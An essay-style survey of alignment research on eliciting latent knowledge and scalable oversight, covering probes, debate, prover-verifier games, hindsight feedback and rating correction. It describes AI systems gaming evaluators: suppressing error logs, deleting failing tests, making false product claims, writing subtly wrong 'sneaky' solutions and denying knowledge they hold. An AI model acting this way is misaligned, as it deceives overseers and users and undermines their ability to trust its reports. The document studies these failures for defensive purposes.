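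These counterexamples come from a deliberately strict method. One researcher proposes a training strategy, another describes any conceivable case in which it would fail, and they reject the strategy if the case survives scrutiny. A strategy that fails this test might still work on every system anyone builds. Most of the counterexamples also assume that simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge, which is an empirical claim made before the systems it describes existed.

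### Hiding information about people

If a good human model makes the simulator easy to learn, developers might try to keep the system from having such a model. They would withhold facts about people and about the training process, so that predicting human answers becomes harder than answering honestly. Christiano considered this approach in 2021 and noted its similarity to Kumar and Garrabrant's case against human models.

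Christiano agreed that this would defeat the specific arguments for expecting a simulator, but thought it was probably a bad approach. Some information always leaks, because anything people make reveals something about how they think, and a simulator can use clues that a direct translator may not need. Hiding facts about human behavior also does little to prevent the detour through camera footage, since the training answers themselves show how people picture the world. Christiano's broader objection was that safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He preferred methods that would work even if the system understood people and its own training well, and would return to hiding information only if other approaches failed.

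Developers would also need to check that the hiding has worked. They could train a second network to extract facts about people from the first one, but the second network would have to start without those facts. Otherwise, its success wouldn't show that the first network contained them. For a language model trained on human writing, the plan would mean giving up most of the training data.

Evaluation-conditioned training, the method that reduced false agreement in arithmetic, tells the model about its evaluator's flaws. Harris and colleagues present it as a way to draw out latent knowledge. In a second experiment, they trained a model only on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant. When they asked the model for unbiased writing, an automated judge rated 65% of its responses even-handed, compared with 50% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82%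 before any slanted training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

The method relies on the model generalizing from the flawed evaluators it has seen to a flawless one. In both experiments, people could easily recognize a good answer. For the vault, the model would have to represent an evaluator who notices tampering that no human could notice, and we can't tell from the training data whether it does.

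### A failure of generalization

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an essay on the diamond problem, attributes the human simulator's fault to the reporter's structure rather than to a desire to look good. The reporter has learned to work out the answer for itself from the footage, when it should be reading it from the predictor. It could do this by reasoning as a human would, or in some other way that happens to match people's answers on the training questions.

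The essay supports this with a simpler case. Suppose developers train a system on questions people can answer, with no predictor and no errors in the data. "Work out the answer" is then at least as simple to learn as "predict what a human would answer", because predicting the human also requires working out the answer. The system will still fail on questions far beyond human ability, because it didn't learn to answer them in training. A reporter that reasons for itself has the same limitation, even though its predictor may contain the answer.

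Teaching the reporter to value honesty wouldn't help if it reasons honestly from misleading footage. Hiding information about human psychology wouldn't help much either, because such a reporter doesn't need to represent people at all. Still, according to the essay, the more human biases show up in the answers, the more likely a system is to learn to predict what people think. A good human model therefore matters most when the training answers contain systematic errors, as they usually do in RLHF.

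The distinction also matters for proposals to build AI without goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organization LawZero, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would predict the behavior of agents without being an agent itself. Removing the motive to influence people would address one source of dishonesty. Friedl and colleagues point out that their theorems still apply to such systems, because the theorems concern which answers fit the training feedback and don't assume the system has goals.

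### Looking inside models for the truth

Researchers can study a small version of the problem by training models to give a flawed supervisor's answers and then searching the models' internal activity for the correct ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using 12 sets of two-choice questions. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. They trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set, producing 96 quirky models.

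The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and score how likely a statement is to be true. They trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. The hardest test used the most difficult quarter of Bob's questions, where the model's own answers were unreliable. The best type of probe scored a random true statement above a random false one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 53%, and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 87%. The best probe recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, it recovered 89%.

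A separate detector learned what a model's activity normally looks like from Alice's easy questions alone. Given a random hard question from Bob and one from Alice, it ranked Bob's as more unusual about 95% of the time. People could use such a detector to flag answers they shouldn't trust, but not to find the right ones.

These results show that a model can give a supervisor's wrong answer while its internal activity still carries the right one. However, while probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. The models also needed to keep the correct answers available because they still had to give them to Alice. And because people already knew the answers to all the questions, a probe that tracked what well-informed people believe would have scored as well as one that tracked the truth. The experiment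 can't distinguish between the two, so the problem of telling truth from human belief applies to the probes as well as to the model's answers.

Later studies trained models to keep secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built a model that gives hints about a secret word without saying it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the group trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective technique was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. These results are encouraging for finding facts that an auditor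 would recognize on sight, but the vault's owners need facts they could not confirm themselves.

*MechELK* (2026) combines several tools for examining a model's internal activity and found latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) got less favorable results from harder tests of methods that use no correct answers, or only answers to much easier questions. They gave a language model a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and in one test they added a note that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The note made the methods worse at identifying the correct solution. Given statements from politicians and other public figures, most methods sorted them by political leaning even when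 the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

One popular method searches for a pattern in the model's activity that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. Truth has this property, but so do the opinions of any consistent person, so the method can find a character's beliefs instead of the facts. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several predictors, and mixing methods that use easy answers with methods that use none. Both helped somewhat, but nothing they tested was reliable on all their challenges. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards. More capable models may represent both truth and people's beliefs more distinctly, and a probe could detect either.

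## The argument that a better model of humans narrows the gap

Many failures of approval-trained systems come from inaccurate models of people. A more accurate reward model, for example, would have penalized the Pong policy that repeated one volley forever. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant to make the failing tests pass wants working code, but a language model that misreads the request may delete the tests. A system with a better model of people can infer what they meant as well as predict what they would approve, so careless instructions do less harm.

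How much this helps depends on how many errors come from misunderstanding. In the earlier worked example, the system solved 60% of its tasks, and an accurate human model widened the gap between approval and correctness from 4 points to 33. That example assumed that understanding people better did nothing for the system's skill at the task. Suppose instead that the system had misread some of the requests it failed on, and that the accurate human model lets it solve those too. If it now solves a share c of all tasks and gives convincing wrong answers to the rest, then

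approval − correctness = 0.95c + 0.90(1 − c) − c = 0.90 − 0.95c

The gap drops below the original 4 points once c passes about 91%, which happens only if misunderstanding caused roughly three quarters of the original failures. Even then, evaluators would accept wrong answers on almost 9% of tasks, up from none. Better understanding can therefore narrow the gap even if the system still seeks approval, but it does little if the system fails because the problems are hard.

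### Whether useful systems can do without human models

In the debate with Garrabrant about systems that don't model humans, Shah argued that any useful system needs some information about what people want, and that how much it needs depends mainly on the task. A system that solves physics problems can know little about people, while one that works in sales must know a lot, whatever kind of feedback its developers use. For this reason, Shah was happy to steer AI toward physics and engineering, but did not expect a plan with very little human modeling to succeed.

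Human oversight also teaches a system about people. Developers can rate only a system's results or also rate its reasoning. Results in physics carry little information about the people who check them, but those people's judgments of what counts as good reasoning carry much more. Garrabrant raised this point and Shah accepted it, guessing that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only about 1% to a marketing system. Shah still wanted that feedback because without it, something like evolution would have to find the system's ways of reasoning, and people might not understand them.

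Garrabrant's main concern by then was detection. Researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, and could then forbid it to think about people at all. But if a system constantly models people for legitimate reasons, researchers would have to distinguish that modeling from manipulation, and Garrabrant saw no hope of doing so. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, and doubted that ignorance of people would protect anyone from a vastly more intelligent system. If such a system had goals, it would have reason to learn about people and could do so quickly, and its developers would never have trained it to help people.

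Both thought a plan without human models was unlikely to work. Garrabrant thought it deserved attention anyway because the alternatives looked so poor. So they mostly disagreed about how well people can oversee a system that understands them.

### What tolerance of noisy labels shows

The writer Zack Davis raised a different objection to Yudkowsky's claim that perfectly learning and maximizing human ratings would be lethal. Neural networks tolerate a lot of bad data. For example, they can learn to recognize handwritten digits from a dataset with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. Davis asked why flawed ratings shouldn't likewise cause a small loss of quality instead of a catastrophe.

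If the twenty noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two. The correct label gives the right digit a third, so it remains the most common and the network learns it. Davis noted that the method works only while the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Systematic errors break this condition. If raters label a certain style of 7 as a 1 in 60% of cases, then 1 is the most common label for those images, and more data will make the network more certain of it. The digit result is reassuring about careless raters, but it doesn't apply to raters who share a misconception.

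Davis's second argument doesn't depend on the digits. Christiano once described a video of a written message offering $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. A human simulator might answer "apple", while a system that recognizes objects much as a person does would not. Davis believes language models mostly reason as people do instead of predicting people, because they get their abilities from human text and the later training on ratings changes them only a little.

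As evidence, Davis cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write summaries and varied the penalty for drifting from the original model. As they reduced the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. The most heavily optimized summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Such text would fool no one, so a reward model that predicted people's judgments better would have given it a low score.

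Davis expects some sycophancy from such training, but considers it much less alarming than a system that bribes or threatens its raters, which would require a large departure from the original model. Wentworth, writing as a fictional pessimist, answered that internet text also makes raters' predictable mistakes easier to learn and exploit. The summary experiment can't settle this, because people caught its errors.

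### Knowing how to fool people and wanting to

A system may know how to fool its evaluators without being inclined to do so. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes the assumption that training on reward must produce a system that seeks reward. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward anyway.

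Turner's case rests on the fact that common training algorithms make highly rewarded outputs more likely. This shapes the network's habits, but the network doesn't need to represent reward or care about it. Training can reinforce a lie only if the system tells it while being trained, so knowing that the lie would win approval is not enough to strengthen it. If the system would tell that lie once in a million answers, the chance of it appearing at all in 10,000 training answers is about 1%. Cotra's argument is therefore weakest for strategies that the system rarely tries.

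In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the network directly in this way. They include PPO, which developers have often used for RLHF. Other algorithms do aim at reward, because they predict the reward of each option and choose the option with the highest. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and their exchange prompted the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Newer evidence gives Gwern's side some support. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that models trained with reinforcement learning but no safety training tended to follow graders' preferences over those of users or developers.

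Turner's argument also doesn't rule out that training can preserve misleading outputs when the system has no motive to mislead, as it did with the robot hand. But it does show that a system's ability to predict what would fool people doesn't necessarily mean it will look for things that fool them. If training has mostly reinforced honest work, the system may use what it knows about people to be helpful.

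### Correcting ratings for what the evaluator believed

Developers could also use a model of the evaluator to correct the ratings. Lang and Forré (2025) explain the idea with the robot hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed they were seeing a grasp could treat their approval as approval of grasping, which they did want, and train the system to grasp. The evaluators' mistake would then do no damage, because the developer's model accounts for it.

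The mathematics comes from the earlier work by Lang and colleagues on deceptive inflation, where evaluators overestimate how well a policy performs, and overjustification, where a policy gives up real performance to make a good impression.

In one example, an agent can suppress error messages. It first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics chips. Success adds 10 points, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6 because people would rather know about a failure. If the log contains only the driver installation, the agent either stopped there or hid a failed attempt to install CUDA.

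Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure. The evaluator then values a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2, and a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. Suppressing the error makes a failure look 2 points better, but actually makes the outcome 1 point worse. The table compares this case with one where the installation rarely works and the evaluator is very suspicious.

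| What the agent does after installing the drivers | 50% success, 50% suspicion: true value | Apparent value | 10% success, 90% suspicion: true value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Standard RLHF selects the agent with the highest apparent value. In the first case, this leads to deceptive inflation: the agent suppresses errors, and the evaluator overestimates its value by 1.5 points. In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the evaluator would then suspect a hidden failure. This leads to overjustification, where RLHF selects an agent that openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the attempt looks better than silence.

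To correct the ratings, developers need to know, for every possible log, how likely the evaluator thinks each course of events that could have produced it. For each log,

rating = sum over possible events of (believed probability × value of the event)

The developers have the ratings and the evaluator's beliefs, so they can try to solve for the evaluator's values. If only one set of values fits the ratings, they recover the true objective, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Otherwise, some ambiguity remains no matter how many ratings they collect.

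The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, developers can infer only their average value from the ratings. Adding 100 points to the value of a success with errors suppressed and subtracting 100 from the value of a success without would leave every rating the same. An agent trained on those values would suppress errors, even if the developers had a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

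Lang and colleagues also give an example where the correction works. An agent installs Python and then may try to install NumPy, a mathematics library. The log reports a NumPy failure but not a success, so the evaluator can't distinguish an agent that installed both from one that stopped after Python. However, the evaluator can recognize an agent that did nothing and one that only failed to install NumPy, and the difference between their ratings is the amount a failure lowers the rating. Adding this amount to the value of installing Python and then failing to install NumPy gives the value of stopping after Python. The rating of the ambiguous log then determines the value of installing both.

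Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated evaluator in two versions of each example. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four tests, and the corrected method chose the right one in three. In the other test, the first case in the table, the corrected agent still suppressed errors. They attribute the success in the second case to luck, since the ambiguity remained. They also constructed a case where some values that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse behavior than standard RLHF does.

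In practice, developers will know the evaluator's beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that where there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes an at most proportional error in the inferred values. The constant of proportionality can be large, though, if the ratings only barely determine the values.

### Evaluators who misunderstand what they see

A person reading a log with thousands of lines doesn't form beliefs about every event behind it. Lang and Forré therefore model beliefs about a limited number of features that people care about. Their model also covers evaluators who see everything but misunderstand some of it, such as a programmer who reads a whole program and misses a security flaw.

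Suppose the evaluator gives valid code 1 point and subtracts 5 for a security flaw. (The point values are hypothetical, but the case follows one of Lang and Forré's examples.) The evaluator reads several programs and misses the only flaw, so the flawed program gets 1 point. The developers can't tell from the ratings how the evaluator feels about flaws, because the evaluator never believed there was one. They could even infer values that reward flaws and still fit the data.

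Suppose the evaluator also rates another valid program, notices a flaw in it, and gives it −4. A flaw must then lower the score by 5 points. If the developers' model shows that the first program also had a flaw and that the evaluator missed it, they can lower that program's score from 1 to −4. The evaluator doesn't have to catch every flaw, as long as the rated examples are varied enough to reveal the value of each feature. In particular, the evaluator must notice each kind of problem that can occur at least some of the time.

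In the diamond vault example, this requirement means only that the owners must have rated some cases in which they believed the diamond was gone. They don't need to understand every way of tampering with the camera. But the developers then need a model that recognizes a missing diamond when the owners can't, which is the original problem of finding a direct translator.

Lang and Forré suggest building the correction from two versions of a large AI model. One receives a full record of what happened and represents it as well as it can. The other represents what the evaluator would believe. Developers fit a simple rule that predicts the evaluator's ratings from the second model's internal activity, then apply the same rule to the first model's. For the robot hand, the rule would give a high score when the second model represented an apparent grasp, and a low score when the first model represented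 a hand that had missed.

Lang and Forré call this a preliminary proposal and ran no experiments on it. They consider the second model the most speculative part. If the evaluator lacks only information, developers can withhold the same information from the model. If the evaluator also lacks expertise, they might prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. Prompting may change a model's answers without changing its internal representations. In the "quirky" models that Mallen and colleagues trained, internal activity often still tracked the truth when the model gave Bob's wrong answers. A simulated evaluator like that would represent facts the real evaluator doesn't know, and the correction would miss the mistakes it was meant to fix.

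Better models of people would improve this correction, but they would also help a policy find outputs where the correction is wrong. Developers would gain only if the correction improved faster than the policy's ability to exploit its remaining errors.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

Both versions of the proposal assume that developers already know what evaluators believe. They can't in general learn this from the ratings, because a rating reflects beliefs and values together. In the CUDA example, the evaluator's rating of a silent log is

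1 − suspicion × (5 + dislike of hidden errors)

Three different evaluators would give the log −2: one with 50% suspicion who subtracts 1 point for hiding an error, one with 60% suspicion who doesn't mind hidden errors, and one with 30% suspicion who subtracts 5 points. Their ratings of every other log can also match, so no amount of rating data can distinguish them, even though they want different things from the agent.

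*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this. It splits a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, and any reward function can produce any behavior if it is paired with the right planner. Someone who eats cake every day may love cake and act sensibly, or hate cake and always do the opposite of what they want.

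Researchers usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, because absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and is therefore perfectly rational. A realistic account, with real desires and particular biases, is more complicated than either. Reversing both its desires and its planning produces an account that is about as simple and fits the person's behavior equally well. This part of the argument depends on the language used to measure simplicity, and they defend it only for reasonable languages.

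Their result counts against the hope that better prediction will reveal what people want, because they assume that the observer can already predict the person perfectly. Further observation therefore can't help, even in new situations. The observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what the person wants or how the person reasons that can't be deduced from behavior.

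People seem to make such assumptions all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so they must share some assumptions. A language model could pick these up from text in which people describe their regrets and explain their mistakes. Developers would still have to decide to treat a statement of regret as evidence of a mistake, but few people would object to that.

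On tasks with a right answer, developers can separate the evaluator's goal from the evaluator's mistakes without a general theory of human irrationality. They can assume that someone who checks a proof wants to know whether it is valid, and would withdraw their approval if shown an error. The problem is more serious for questions of taste, or for trade-offs such as whether a log should be tidy or complete, because developers may have no independent way to decide whether a rating is an error or a preference.

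### When a helpful assistant withholds information

Even a system that shares people's goals may not always keep them informed. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study an assistant that shares the human's objective but has to learn what that objective is. They ask whether the assistant would ever choose an action that gives the human less information when an otherwise equivalent action would give more.

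An assistant trying to help a person would sometimes withhold information from them, for three reasons. It may choose what the person sees in order to signal information that only the assistant has. It may limit the person's information so that their next choice reveals a preference. It may also expect the person to choose worse with complete information. Suppose a person picks between two options with the same noise that reward models assume, and the better option leads by either 3 points or 7, with equal probability. A person who knows only the average lead of 5 errs 0.7% of the time and loses about 0.03 points on average. If the assistant reveals the exact lead, the person errs 4.7% of the time when it is 3 and almost never when it is 7, and the average loss rises to about 0.07 points. An assistant with an accurate model of this person would therefore withhold the exact lead.

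This differs from deceptive inflation because the assistant withholds information for the human's benefit. A human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about what is going on, but with more uncertainty. Emmons and colleagues also found ways to remove some of the incentive to withhold information. If the human can state their preferences, the assistant doesn't need to test them by limiting information. But in their simulations, the incentive grew with the amount of private information the assistant had.

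## The argument that the evaluator's strength decides the outcome

Developers can also improve the evaluator instead of changing what the policy knows about people. OpenAI's researchers did this for the simulated robot hand by adding white lines to the scene so that viewers could judge depth. If viewers can tell whether the hand is holding the object, a policy gains nothing from faking a grasp, even if it predicts the viewers perfectly. Research on scalable oversight extends this idea to harder tasks by looking for ways to help people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. On this view, an accurate model of people is harmless as long as the output that most convinces the evaluator is also the correct one.

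The evaluator doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. In the earlier example, the system could solve 60% of its tasks, and evaluators approved 90% of convincing wrong answers but only 40% of admissions of ignorance. If better tools cut approval of convincing wrong answers to 45%, the system still bluffs on every task it can't solve, and evaluators accept wrong answers on 18% of all tasks. If the tools cut approval to 35%, admitting ignorance wins more approval than bluffing, so the system admits ignorance and the accepted errors disappear. An accurate human model now helps, because a system that overestimated its chances of fooling the evaluators would go on bluffing. For this to happen, approval must fall below 40% even for the most convincing errors the system can find.

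Supporters of scalable oversight think evaluators can get below such thresholds because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A completed sudoku, for example, takes only a few minutes to check. But an evaluator who lacks the relevant information or skill may be unable to check an answer, and many of the proposed methods use AI to make up for that.

### Debate and consultancy

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. If one system made a false argument, the other would have a reason to point out the flaw, so the judge would not have to find it. In an early test, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions.

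*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with language models as the debaters. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, choosing between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. In debate, two models with the full story each defended a different answer for three rounds and could respond to each other's earlier arguments. In consultancy, a single model with the full story defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and answered questions about it. In both formats, the judge saw only the question, the two answers and a transcript of up to 900 words. The models could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text exactly.

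| Judge | Accuracy without help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the speakers more persuasive. One model wrote several versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one the judge would probably find most convincing. The second model hadn't seen the story, so it chose mostly by how the argument would come across and was, in effect, a model of the judge. As it chose from more versions, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Better prediction of the judge therefore helped or harmed accuracy depending on whether the speaker had an opponent.

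The more persuasive models gained more when they defended the correct answer in debate, but in consultancy they gained more when they defended the wrong one. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve their defense of wrong ones. A debater can also quote a passage its opponent left out. In the human consultancy trials, judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the key quotations from a model defending the wrong answer.

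More capable judge models did clearly better in debate but hardly any better in consultancy. Taking a majority vote over several judgments raised accuracy by four percentage points in debate and slightly lowered it in consultancy. A more capable judge who hears only one side still hasn't seen the missing passage, so an evaluator's strength depends on the procedure as well as on the evaluator's ability.

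The outcome also depends on evidence that the speakers can't make up. When language models judged arguments without quotations, their accuracy fell in both arrangements. They did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments mostly helped the side that was wrong. In debate, people's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident on about 65% of the questions and right on 94% of those.

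The trend with persuasiveness comes from language-model judges, because the main human trials compared the arrangements at only one level of persuasiveness. The debaters knew more than the judges but did not necessarily reason better. They were models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, which current systems far surpass. A debater that reasons better than the judge might win with an argument that no short quotation can refute.

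### Training a solver to satisfy a weaker checker

Khan and colleagues selected among the outputs of existing models. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, instead trained a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one could check. The strong model (the prover) solved grade-school mathematics problems, and the weaker model (the verifier) scored the solutions. In one of the main experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

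Training alternated between the verifier and the prover. The verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then learned two roles, and its prompt specified which to play. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that did. The cycle then repeated with a new verifier, trained on solutions that included the prover's latest ones.

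Kirchner and colleagues want the pair to meet two conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means that

for every prover of this type and every problem: if the solution is wrong, the verifier rejects it

Soundness must hold even against the provers that predict the verifier best, so it is a precise version of the claim that a strong enough evaluator makes an accurate model of the human harmless. Real verifiers are only approximately sound, and the researchers could test theirs against only a few kinds of attack.

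They also tested whether the solutions became easier for people to check, giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. When a prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. With the alternating training, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and correct much more often, though not as often as those of the prover trained only for correctness.

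The contractors became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the errors in them grew subtler over the rounds. This result comes from a pilot study that may have had design flaws. The helpful and sneaky provers were a single network given different prompts, so the same training produced both clearer correct solutions and more deceptive wrong ones.

Both roles depended on a reward that included the true answer. In another experiment, the only reward was the verifier's score, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. Provers learned to get high scores with wrong solutions, and the researchers stopped each round when the provers' accuracy fell below 20%. After they retrained the verifier on these solutions, accuracy generally took longer to fall that far, and with some verifiers in later rounds it stayed above 20% for all 8,000 training steps. A pilot study found no significant change in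 how accurately people judged the solutions. The researchers still needed known answers to retrain the verifier. They hoped that provers would also write clear solutions to problems without known answers, but did not test this.

### Rating after the consequences

People often rate advice before they find out whether it was good, so their rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the adviser can influence that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose hindsight feedback, in which evaluators learn the outcome before they give a rating. Since real consequences can be slow or harmful, a language model simulates them. The model doesn't see the conversation, so the adviser can't persuade it to predict a good outcome.

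In their main test, a chatbot advised customers who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customers had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored the result as follows:

- no purchase: 0
- a product that fails the requirement: −1
- a suitable product: lowest price of any suitable product ÷ price paid

A customer who pays $500 when a suitable product costs $400 therefore scores 0.8. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two of the three products had 8K resolution when none did. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and the score rose.

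Simulated customers supplied all the training ratings. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use the finished chatbots:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
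| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not distinguish between the two chatbots, even though one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight, the same kind of evaluator had the missing information. Hindsight works less well when a decision prevents the evaluator from seeing its consequences. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not have found out that a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a purchase.

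The simulator can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do little harm because the chatbot cannot influence them. But the chatbot could still learn which products the simulator overrates and steer customers toward those. This matters most for advice whose real results take years to appear, because developers then have little data to correct the simulator with.

### Work that a program can check

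A program can do most of the judging of mathematical proofs. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the proof assistant Lean eases a bottleneck in mathematics, where nobody can personally verify every result they rely on. A person or an AI system writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A persuasive explanation has no effect on the kernel, so knowing human psychology doesn't help get a false step past it.

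In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, and about 45% came with Lean code. The three papers it withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains that Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people must still check that this statement is the one in the paper.

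The post uses the example of Fermat's last theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean produces a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as valid code, though it would reject any attempted proof. An expert would spot this mistake at once, but longer statements are much harder to check. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's standard library.

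For about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could still have concluded that the proof of the conjecture had been checked. Machine checking therefore leaves the evaluator with less work, but that work still requires care.

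### Work that only people can judge

Nobody has a program that can tell whether a research idea is promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, and almost all the models' scores were indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

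The researchers were not especially strong evaluators at first, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues had them talk through their disagreements in pairs and kept only the judgments in which the researchers felt strongly confident. Restricting the test to pairs of proposals with clearly different scores raised it to 77%. Discussion is an easy way to strengthen evaluators, and it exposed simple mistakes, such as one person misreading a proposal. But researchers can agree and still be wrong, so a model that disagrees with them could in principle be right about which project would succeed.

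AI models do much better when they are scored on results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts' best attempts and reached the same score with less than half as much computing for its experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten problems in other models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

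Those agents worked toward public benchmarks, which a system can learn to exploit, so Chen and colleagues tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized. The improvements held up. They contrast this work with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where flawed human judgment could miss an automated researcher's errors. Current models can thus do excellent research when the results can be measured, but they can't yet be trusted to judge research without such a measure, which is where evaluators most need their help.

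### Shared blind spots and new targets

A second AI assistant adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the worked example, approval of convincing wrong answers has to fall from 90% to below 40% before the system will admit ignorance. One assistant that catches half of these answers lowers approval to 45%. A second assistant that catches half of the rest lowers it to 22.5%, and the system stops bluffing. If the second assistant misses the same wrong answers as the first, approval stays at 45% and the system keeps bluffing. If the system can also predict which wrong answers the assistants will miss, it can give only those answers, and approval returns to 90%.

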